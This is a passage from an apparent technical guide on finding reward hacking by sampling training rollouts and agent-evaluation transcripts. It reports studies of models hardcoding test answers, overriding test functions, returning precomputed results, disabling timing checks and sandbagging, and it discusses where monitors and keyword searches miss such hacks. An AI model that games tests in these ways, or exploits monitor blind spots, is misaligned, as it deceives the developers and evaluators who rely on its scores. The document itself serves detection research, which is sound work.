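A reader who draws rollouts from around a jump in reward is selecting by time, and the same ratio applies. In the invented run's short episode, half of the rollouts in two consecutive steps behaved strangely, and these made up 0.5% of the run. If the episode caused a visible jump in reward and the reader drew from a 20-step window that included it, 5% of the rollouts in the window would be strange, an enrichment of ten. If the behavior had no effect on reward, the reader would have no reason to choose that window.

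Comparing the average reward before and after each step, as described earlier, finds the middle of a gradual rise. By then some of the "before" rollouts may already show the new behavior. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use a formula that looks for the start of a change. For a curve *f* and a spacing Δ, it picks the step

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; [f(t + \Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t - \Delta)]$$

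The first bracket is the rise over the next Δ steps and the second is the rise over the previous Δ steps, so the formula picks the point where the curve's slope increases most. They applied it to training loss, a measure of prediction error, but the arithmetic works for reward too. Because the formula takes a difference of differences, it is more sensitive to noise, and the curve should be smoothed first.

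The average over all prompts can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues show that many such changes at different times add up to a smooth curve, and they look for them by grouping training examples whose individual curves move together. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) followed 1,495 mathematics problems through a reinforcement-learning run. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but the success rate on 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once by at least 0.125.

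Curves for single prompts are noisy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a model on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps, then repeated part of the run from one checkpoint with different random choices. In one repeat, about 120 prompts went from no correct answer in 64 attempts to at least one, and about 116 went the other way. Many of these changes could be luck, because a prompt with a constant 2% success rate has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A jump is more convincing if the prompt keeps its higher success rate, or if many similar prompts improve together.

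Zhu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed so they could follow each one. A reader has the same reason to use identical prompts on both sides of a jump. If prompts change at every step, a batch of easy ones raises the average without any change in the model. If pass rates in the invented run vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average reward over 64 prompts per step would typically move up or down by about 4 points from the choice of prompts alone. The invented run never repeats a prompt, so its log contains no matched pairs. The reader would have to run the checkpoints from either side of the jump on the same list of prompts.

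The jump itself may take many training steps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a language model that graded answers during training, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. They counted hacking as starting at the step where two measures had both risen: the gap between the flawed reward and the original one, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the flaw. In a run with a bonus for a certain format, that step ranged from 301 to 443, depending on the thresholds they set. A window of ten steps would catch only a small part of such a change.

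They argue that a single answer exploiting the flaw may look fluent and normal, and that readers can see the pattern only by comparing early and late answers. Their automated detector looks for a difference between widely separated steps, then narrows the interval. It found all six cases of hacking, and its best version missed the reference intervals by a total of 11 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged outputs one step at a time each missed three of the six. A human reader can search the same way, by reading a few rollouts from the beginning and end of the run, writing down what has changed, and then checking the middle.

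The search should also cover the steps before hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict hacking before training begins, defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. The first examples can appear much earlier, and reading them may show how the model found the exploit.

### Outliers in length and format

Readers can select rollouts by length or format instead of reward. This is most useful for behaviors that the reward does little to distinguish. A pass/fail reward gives zero to an honest mistake, a refusal and endless repetition, but their lengths are likely to differ. Very short rollouts may be refusals or attempts that the model gave up early. Very long ones may be loops or attempts at hard problems.

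Selecting by both reward and length can work better than selecting by either alone. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. Suppose that in the invented run all the hacks, meaning code written for the visible tests, are among the shortest tenth of passing rollouts. Then 1,024 of the 8,192 rollouts in that tenth, or 12.5%, are hacks. Selecting passes raises the share of hacks by a factor of 2.5, and taking the shortest tenth of those raises it by a further factor of ten. If the hacks are of ordinary length, selecting short rollouts doesn't raise their share, and if they are long, it removes them.

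Sometimes training scores length or format, directly or indirectly. DeepSeek rewarded its models for using the required tags, so outputs without them would tend to become rarer during training, and a search for missing tags would mostly find early rollouts. A learned reward model may also score long answers higher, even if nobody intended it to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high reward then yields longer answers that are no better. The longest rollouts and the highest-reward rollouts would then overlap, and a reader who opens both groups would see less variety than expected.

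Choosing by length can also favor later training steps, because outputs may grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's answers did. If the longest rollouts of the invented run all come from the last 50 steps, about 9.5% of them will open with flattery, compared with 3.5% of the pool. Ranking rollouts by length within each step avoids this. The false claims in behavior (d) appear in 1% of the chosen rollouts under either ranking, since they are equally common in short and long rollouts.

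The table sets out what a reader can expect from each rule, with letters and figures from the invented run.

| Rule | Enriches | Leaves unchanged | Thins out or removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards in the pool | Successful hacks (a), 2.5 times with pass/fail and 100 times if all lie in the top 1%; wrong answers that the grader accepted; easy prompts | False claims (d) | Repetition (b), refusals, crashes |
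| Lowest rewards in the pool | Repetition (b), 1.7 times with pass/fail; refusals; failed hacks; broken environments; correct answers that the grader rejected; impossible prompts | False claims (d) | Successful hacks (a) |
| Best and worst within a prompt | Whatever separates success from failure on the same task, especially a lone hack on a hard prompt | False claims (d); flattery (c) is equally common in best and worst | Anything that gives all of a prompt's rollouts the same reward |
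| Before and after a jump | Behaviors that began or spread at that time and changed the reward; effects of new settings | False claims (d) | Behaviors confined to other steps; slow trends such as flattery (c) show little contrast |
| Longest and shortest | Repetition (b), 250 times in the longest 0.4%; refusals and shortcuts, if they are short | False claims (d); flattery (c), if the reader ranks within each step | Behaviors found only at ordinary lengths |
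| Format failures | Cut-off answers, mixed languages, missing tags | False claims (d) | Hacks and other behaviors in well-formed answers |

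## Agent evaluations: reading the highest- and lowest-scoring runs

An agent evaluation gives a model tasks to carry out with tools, such as speeding up a program or breaking into a practice server, and scores each attempt, which evaluators usually call a run rather than a rollout. The score doesn't change the model, but a model that learned to exploit scoring programs during training may do the same in an evaluation. In several evaluations, researchers searched the same runs using more than one method, which gives some idea of what each method misses.

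### Looking for cheating among the highest scores

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes a search for reward hacking by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR used two sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. RE-Bench contains AI research problems that require experimentation and efficient use of computing power. HCAST contains software, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks.

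METR started with the RE-Bench runs that had unusually high scores. One task asked for a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it instead of doing the computation itself. It also disabled a step needed to measure the running time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

METR found reward hacking in three families of tasks by following up on high scores. It then read every o3 run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts at hacking had failed. METR could use the high scores to identify tasks open to cheating, but not to tell how often the model tried it. It could still have missed hacking in another family if every attempt there had failed, because no high score would have drawn attention to it.

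*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also reports failed hacks. The experiment gave coding agents programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. On 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded answers to test cases three times, and two of those solutions still failed the visible tests. It also wrote 30 solutions that relied on shortcuts, such as always printing 0 for large inputs, and 24 of them failed. Someone who read only the passing runs would have seen one of the three hacks and six of the 30 shortcuts. The true numbers may be higher, since people mainly checked runs that an automated method had flagged.

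*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic documented two runs in which the model recovered an answer key and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

METR couldn't pick out runs by their high scores on HCAST, where many tasks are pass/fail and no score can exceed 1. Instead, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts, point to any cheating and estimate the probability that the agent had cheated on purpose. METR reports that both this monitor and the high-score rule had a very high false-positive rate, so it used them only to choose runs for people to review.

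METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs, though METR may have missed some cases. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools, was different.

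Some of the gap may come from the way METR searched. It read every run in the affected RE-Bench families, but on HCAST people reviewed only runs the monitor had flagged. If the monitor missed half the hacks on HCAST, the true ratio would be about 21 instead of 43, which is still a large difference.

### Comparing the two methods on the same runs

METR tested its two methods against each other on a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The high-score rule had to work alone here, without the follow-up reading of other runs in the same family. People confirmed five hacks in total:

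| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| High-score rule found it | 2 | 1 |
| High-score rule missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The monitor found four of the five known hacks and the high-score rule found three, but this doesn't show that the monitor was better. The methods disagreed about only three hacks, and because three is an odd number, one method had to find at least one more than the other.

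The counts are also too small to estimate precisely what share of hacks each method catches. The high-score rule caught two of the four hacks the monitor found (95% confidence interval 7% to 93%), and the monitor caught two of the three the rule found (95% confidence interval 9% to 99%). The comparison does show that each method can miss a real hack, since one example is enough to establish that.

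The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. The high-score rule found half of the monitor's cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases if the methods miss hacks independently. It found three, so the total would be about six, one more than METR knew of. But the methods probably don't miss hacks independently. A hack that failed, and that the model never described in its transcript, would be hard for either method to find, so six may well be too low. METR concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of hacking. It also called its monitor crude and thought a much more accurate one might be feasible.

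The human reviewers also had difficulty identifying reward hacking. METR says it can be easy to recognize when the model explains its plan, but otherwise a reviewer may need to know the task and study the code. METR also had to decide what to count as reward hacking. In one task, the agent often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were no answers to find. METR counted these runs because the model might have learned the behavior by hacking in training. A team that counted only attempts with some chance of working would report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

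### Fifteen suspicious cases and ten random ones

METR also wanted to know whether the hacking it had seen in o3's outputs showed up in the model's private reasoning, its *chain of thought*. METR wrote a prompt that had a model rate how likely a piece of reasoning and the accompanying output were to contain reward hacking. OpenAI ran this classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had previously made to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-rated instances and 10 drawn at random from the rest.

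METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it was about reward hacking. The reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its visible output, though it was terse and often not in complete sentences. The arrangement let an outside group check a developer's model without seeing all of its reasoning.

Reading the 15 top-rated instances tests whether the classifier's highest ratings can be trusted, but not how accurate its middling ratings are. The accuracy of those middling ratings matters for counting hacks and for deciding how far down the list to read.

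The ten random instances can reveal a classifier that misses hacking on a large scale. If half of the remaining 2,737 instances contained hacking, ten random draws would almost certainly include some. If only 2% did, or about 55 instances, the chance of seeing at least one would be 18%. Ten clean instances would still be consistent with a hacking rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. METR doesn't report a separate result for the ten. A reader looking for missed hacks would do better to read the instances ranked just below the top 15, and would need a much larger random sample to estimate how many remained.

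### Why a collection of labeled runs doesn't give a base rate

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for reward hacking and other behaviors that can distort an evaluation. The transcripts come from 21 models and 403 tasks, mostly in HCAST and RE-Bench. METR found the naturally occurring hacks by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using models to classify transcripts. People reviewed every hack before it went into the collection.

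This produced 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and 32 unprompted runs in which a model gave up with plenty of resources left. METR also included 1,505 runs in which it had prompted or edited the model's behavior to produce clearer examples, mainly of *sandbagging* (performing badly on purpose).

Without those 1,505 runs, about 9,400 remain, and 103 hacks would be 1.1% of them. METR warns against reading the label frequencies as base rates. Some tasks are more likely than others to produce anomalous scores, and people reviewed only some of the runs. Nobody knows how likely a given hack was to enter the collection, so weighting can't correct the 1.1%.

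The search may have missed more cases than it found. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but nobody has thoroughly checked, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. Only 171 unprompted runs in the whole collection have a label for any of the behaviors. The 490 wouldn't all be reward hacking, though, and METR based the 6% on the runs it had reviewed, which may differ from the rest.

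MALT is more useful for testing monitors, which was its purpose. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs they should have, at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs. Those rates help explain the false positives in the o3 study. If 0.7% of runs contain hacks, and a monitor flags 85% of those and 5% of the others, only about one in nine flagged runs will contain a hack.

A monitor may also do worse on new runs than on MALT. People found MALT's natural examples with the help of scores, keywords or other models. A hack that all of these missed isn't among the labeled examples, so missing it doesn't lower a monitor's score. METR notes that the natural examples are few and lack diversity, and that the prompted ones are often obvious.

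### How METR's later evaluations handled cheating

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used a monitor based on GPT-5 on RE-Bench as well as HCAST. The monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27. Human reviewers confirmed 14 of those as reward hacks, about 4% of all the runs. The same monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models at a similar false-positive threshold. The share of correct flags and the 95% were both encouraging, though the 95% again excludes hacks that nobody had found.

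METR rescored the 14 runs as failures, which lowered its estimate of the model's *time horizon* from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's overall assessment of the model didn't depend on the difference.

In January, METR (2026) also removed 15 tasks from its suite and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to hack or the scoring had errors. Fixing a task prevents some hacks that a reader would otherwise have to find afterwards, but hacking rates from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

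By June, the treatment of cheating could decide the result. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

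| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It also thought the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

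Cheating is a particular problem among successes on long tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. This can't be compared directly with the 0.7% for o3 on HCAST, because o3 is an earlier model and its figure included failures and short tasks. But one would expect a higher share of cheating where honest success is difficult.

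Gabor and colleagues found a sharper contrast between problems with faulty tests and clearly specified ones. Nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, which made them difficult to pass honestly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed the visible tests on seven of these, and four of the seven passes were hacks. It also passed the visible tests on 114 of the 145 clearly specified problems, with one hack. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference fits the earlier advice to read successes on hard prompts.

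### What failed runs revealed

Reading low-scoring runs can reveal faults in the evaluation. METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were broken, either because they required abilities or access the agent lacked or because their instructions were ambiguous. Excluding seven such tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

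METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failures. Reading failed runs can reveal why a score is too low, but it can't reveal a faulty test that lets wrong answers pass. An evaluator who corrects the score after reading only failures will therefore tend to raise it.

Dubois and colleagues also found refusals in low-scoring Cybench transcripts, which meant that some models hadn't really attempted the task. A run passed only if the agent submitted the correct *flag*, a hidden piece of text that proves it has solved the exercise. An agent that refused to continue couldn't pass, so low-scoring runs were a good place to look for refusals. Reading the transcripts uncovered the problem without anyone having to guess how a refusal would be worded. The keyword search missed some refusals because the wording varied, especially between generations of models.

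The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a larger review of the same kind. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 private security exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were more than 10,000 words long. The reviewers began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten exercises.

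The reviewers found several reasons for failure that a pass rate would not show. Some models refused the task. Others tried for a while, then declared it impossible, asked the user for help or stopped calling tools. One model kept switching between approaches, and another repeated the same messages and tool calls. They also noticed that one model used emotional language, which had no obvious connection to its score. A sample of failures can reveal a general habit like this, but it can't show whether the habit is as common in successful runs.

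The reviewers then used simple measurements to see how widespread the problems were. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of those from a model labeled B4 had around 800. In these long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

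These refusals were among the longest transcripts because the evaluation did not limit the number of submissions. After each refusal, the scaffold reported a wrong answer and let the model continue. Runs of fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes. Looking for refusals among the shortest runs would be reasonable in many evaluations, but here it would have missed these.

A keyword search confirmed the problem. One standard refusal phrase appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The AI Security Institute's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, gives 10% for refusals and 30% for policy warnings but attributes the two figures to different agents.

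The reviewers used a language model to look for problems that were harder to catch with keywords, such as agents giving up. Checking one message at a time worked more reliably than giving the model a whole transcript, but it was expensive. A set of scans on 90 failed transcripts, ten from each tested model, cost about £300. Scanning all 6,390 transcripts at the same price would have cost about £21,000, although successful runs were shorter and would have cost less. The reviewers spot-checked the results but didn't measure the scanner's accuracy statistically.

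The review found that the model B4 hadn't engaged with the exercises in at least 30% of its attempts, so the AI Security Institute couldn't tell from its pass rate whether it was able to solve them. The institute recommends that future reviews use a fixed procedure for recording what readers see, and a sampling method that can put statistical bounds on how common each behaviour is.

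## Open training runs: reward jumps and outliers in length or format

During training, unlike in an evaluation, a hack that earns reward becomes more common, so a reader has limited time to find it while it is still rare. Several groups have published training runs in which they knew about a flaw in the grader and used programs to label the rollouts. We can use their results to estimate what a reader would have found with each sampling rule, and when.

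### A coding run in which the model can replace the tests

*SimHack* describes one such setup, which trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 992 programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but doesn't show the function. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader runs the model's version. The model tends to start doing this within about 80 to 100 training steps.

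Each step normally uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own tests. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5, so the reward curve doesn't distinguish them. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model in this environment, and 24.2% of rollouts were hacks at step 80 of one run.

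A rough calculation shows how much warning a reader might get. It assumes that one rollout in 1,000 is a hack at the start and that the odds of hacking grow by the same factor at every step, reaching 24.2% at step 80. It also assumes that honest solutions stay at 20% of rollouts, so hacks replace only failures. The table gives the chance of finding at least one hack when opening 20 rollouts from around each step.

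| Step | Share of hacks | Chance in 20 random rollouts | Chance in 20 passing rollouts | Points added to mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 1% | 18% | 62% | 0.03 |
| 65 | 10% | 88% | Over 99% | 0.3 |
| 80 | 24.2% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0.7 |
| 96 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.5 |

On these assumptions, hacks grow from 1% to 50% of rollouts in about 60 steps. Someone who reads passing rollouts will probably see a hack near the start of that period, while someone who waits for a jump in reward won't notice until halfway through. If pass rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, drawing 16 new prompts at each step is enough to move the mean reward by about 0.2 points. The hack adds more than that only when it makes up nearly a tenth of all rollouts.

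A format check could find the hack even earlier. The prompt asks for a method inside a class called Solution, and the hack requires another function outside it. A program that lists every answer with an extra function would catch the hack the first time it appears, probably within the first few steps. It would also list some legitimate answers, because the model sometimes writes a harmless run_tests() alongside a correct solution. But somebody has to think of checking for extra functions before knowing about the hack.

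Real runs don't follow such a smooth curve. *SimHack* collected 325 runs, most of them with this loophole, and found that the step at which half the rollouts were hacks varied widely, even between runs with identical settings. In five runs of a recipe, that step differed from the median for five other runs of the same recipe by 24% on average. Using more rollouts per prompt or training on easy problems first could make it come earlier. A higher hacking rate before training didn't necessarily make it come earlier, so a random sample from the starting model is a poor guide to how long the reader will have before hacks become common.

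The number of hacks also depends on how a hack is defined. Li and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if it passes the weak check and fails the real tests. *SimHack* also counts failed attempts, and correct solutions that come with a rigged test function. A reader who uses the wider definition may notice sooner that the model has started hacking, because a rigged test doesn't change the reward when the solution is correct.

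Li and colleagues provide some support for starting with prompts on which few rollouts passed. Their formula gives a lone passing rollout in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.75, but gives each of eight passing rollouts only 0.97, so a lone hack on a hard prompt affects the model much more. They ran the real tests on about a third of the passing rollouts, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, and penalized the hacks they caught. Hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still hacks late in training.

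This test used an automatic checker to correct a model, so it doesn't measure how quickly a person would discover an unknown hack. Checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones when a caught hack received only the reward of an ordinary failure.

### Jumps with innocent causes, and hacks that fail

Qwen3-4B's mean reward rises by 0.3 points when a tenth of its rollouts become hacks, and it would rise by the same amount if the model learned to solve another tenth of the problems honestly. A reader can't tell which happened from the reward curve alone, but can find out by running the real tests on passing rollouts from before and after the rise.

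Fixing a grader can also make the reward jump. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, but the grader rejects one correct answer in five because of a formatting error. The pass rate rises from 40% to 50% at the step where somebody fixes the error, although the model's answers are no better. Regrading the old rollouts with the fixed grader would remove the jump.

Reading only the rollouts that pass misses hacks that fail the tests. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained for competitive programming and reports a manual inspection of 700 of the model's answers to benchmark problems. Sixty answers contained a hacking pattern, usually sample inputs and outputs copied into the code, and 59 of those failed all the hidden tests. The other was the only one of the 566 passing answers with such a pattern, and it also contained a correct general solution.

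Someone who read every passing answer would therefore have found only one leftover fragment of a hack. The 134 failures contained 59 hacks, or 44%, about five times the rate in all 700 answers. The hacks were visible mainly among the failures because the hidden tests were good enough to defeat them. METR's failed hacks on RE-Bench showed the same pattern, but here people inspected every answer, so the comparison between passes and failures doesn't depend on how they searched.

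Hacks that are rare early in training can also matter more than common errors that look similar. *SimHack* includes a second loophole, in which code earns full reward for passing only the examples printed in the prompt. At first, many of the rollouts that exploit it are ordinary incorrect programs that happen to pass the examples. Code that hardcodes the example answers is much rarer, but it eventually dominates the run. A reader who randomly sampled these rollouts early on and reported only the most common problem would have left out the hardcoding.

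### An open replication with two rises

Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) and released some of the checkpoints and rollouts. The researchers planted three loopholes in a set of programming problems, such as a way to end the program with a success code before the tests ran, and used automatic scorers to track the hacking.

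When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most of the settings tried. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 artificial documents instead of the prompt. The two Olmo models then learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

The problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and passing the tests earned four of the five points. A large rise in reward would therefore probably come mostly from hacking. But in some long runs the reward later fell to near zero and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly, which the researchers could not explain.

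A rule that finds the largest jump in reward could select the second rise. The rollouts just before it would come from a model that had already hacked and then broken down, so comparing rollouts from before and after the rise would show how the model recovered, not how it first found the exploit. The reader should look at every large rise, starting with the earliest, and also at the collapse. Correct use of the reasoning tags alone was worth one point, so a reward near zero suggests that most outputs failed even to use the tags correctly. If so, a list of format failures would contain nearly the whole batch.

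Golechha and colleagues also found that some models reasoned about solving the problem properly and then submitted a hack. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably take such a rollout for an honest attempt. These rollouts seemed more common with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, though the researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

The replication also shows how much a chosen transcript can differ from the average. The researchers published striking examples of misbehavior, which they said they had picked by hand. For one of the most misaligned models, the measured rate was 65% in one test but between 2.5% and 5.5% in three others. For most of these measurements, the researchers also chose a checkpoint from right after hacking peaked, so the rates don't describe the whole run.

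### Slow climbs

*Investigating reward hacking*, by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes runs with no useful jump in reward. The group trained Qwen 3 models on programming problems, each with one secure checker and one that the model could exploit, and measured hacking as the difference between the rewards from the two checkers. In the run shown, this difference rose about a fifth as fast as the reward.

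Many of the rollouts that produced the difference were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weaker checker missed, rather than hacks of the intended kind. Sorting by the difference would still be a good way to find rollouts to read, but counting those rollouts would overstate how often the model hacked.

Wang and colleagues planted flaws in a language model that graded answers against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, using medical questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the settings. Some runs climbed slowly and others changed quickly. The table gives the main estimate of when hacking began and the range of estimates from 12 combinations of thresholds. A narrow range means the change was sharp.

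| What the flawed grader favored | Tasks | Onset step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm closing tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 |
| A three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 |

Even the sharp changes might be hard to see on the reward chart. In a typical run, the training reward kept climbing while the reward from the unflawed grader leveled off or fell, so a developer with only the training reward curve would see what looked like steady progress. At the onset, the flaw had added only about 0.08 to 0.12 points to the average reward, out of a possible 0.5. The researchers could locate the change because they had both rewards and knew which shortcut to count.

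The format shortcut spread especially slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. This may be because Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked to.

People could recognize the shortcuts once they knew what to look for. Five of the researchers labeled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing which period each came from. All five gave the same label to 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the other 35. But the labelers had definitions and examples of each shortcut, so this is only weak evidence that a reader would notice self-praise, for example, without being told about it.

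In an ordinary run, comparing scores from two graders can help the reader choose which outputs to read. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with the grader used in training and with a stronger one from a different model family. If one grader consistently gives higher scores, the gap between them stays constant. If the gap grows, the model may be learning to tailor its answers to the training grader, and the reader can read the answers that only that grader accepts.

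This doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a trained checkpoint with the model it started from. Strong graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the same class of graders preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. Two graders using that rubric could agree while the answers got worse, so a reader would need to compare the old and new answers without it.

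### Estimating a hacking rate before hacks are common

EleutherAI tried to measure the chance of a hack while hacks were still too rare to find easily by sampling. It used *importance sampling*, which meant making hacks more likely and then giving each one less weight to compensate. A reader who deliberately oversamples suspicious rollouts can correct for it in a similar way.

They first trained a copy of the model on hacked solutions with no reasoning. The copy then wrote reasoning that often led to a hack, and the researchers gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. For *m* attempts at one problem, the estimated hacking rate is

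$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt *i* ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The opening words are $y_i$, $p(y_i)$ is the chance that the original model would have written them, and $q(y_i)$ is the chance that the copy would. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely to write some opening, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

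The researchers also measured the rate directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints. The estimates were far too low early in training and too high later.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The method can produce an impossible rate like 140% because a few attempts may get very large weights. The early errors are more dangerous. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek's, the first estimate would imply almost no chance of even one hack, while the measured rate would imply about 1,500. The measured rate is uncertain because it is based on only two hacks in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold error.

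The estimates were too low because the copy reached hacks differently from the original model. The copy's reasoning usually mentioned the exploit near the start. But in 62.5% of the 56 real hacks at checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The original model had reasoned normally and then written code that happened to exploit the checker. The copy seldom produced the normal openings that led to these hacks, so the sample mostly missed them. In theory, a very rare draw with an enormous weight would make up for this, but a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to include one.

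By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of hacks lacked words about cheating in their reasoning. A reader who searches for such words would therefore miss most of the early hacks and find most of the later ones. The early hacks looked accidental, so a reader could easily dismiss them as bugs.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. After three checkpoints, but not after two, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which a type of hack later became common from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that hadn't trained on hacks at all, which made the task easy. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example solutions, so the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning. Amplifying the change between two checkpoints is another way to reveal rare behaviors early.

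### Length and format: a few odd outputs or all of them

A list of outliers is useful only if most outputs are normal. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes a run that ended with abnormal outputs for every prompt. He trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was minus the distance from that length. The model learned to fill its 256-token limit with random numbers.

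The reward favors short answers, and the model probably wrote numbers, though they were bad answers, because they take up fewer characters than prose at the token limit. A number can use one token per digit, so 256 digits would score −236. The same number of tokens in English takes up about 1,000 characters, so a summary cut off at the limit would score about −980. Once all eight rollouts for each prompt had the same length, they also had the same reward, and the model stopped improving.

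A list of the longest outputs would not help at that point, because every output would be the same length. Any random rollout would show the problem, and so would a chart of the share of outputs at the length limit. An outlier list could have helped only earlier, when a few rollouts contained strings of numbers and the rest were still summaries. In the invented run, by contrast, the endless repetition affected 0.2% of rollouts and was easiest to find by length.

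The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero also grew longer across the whole distribution during training. An answer that would have been unusually long early in the run could be ordinary later, so listing the outliers separately for each step would hide the growth. A chart of average length shows it, and comparing answers to the same prompts from early and late checkpoints shows what the extra words are for.

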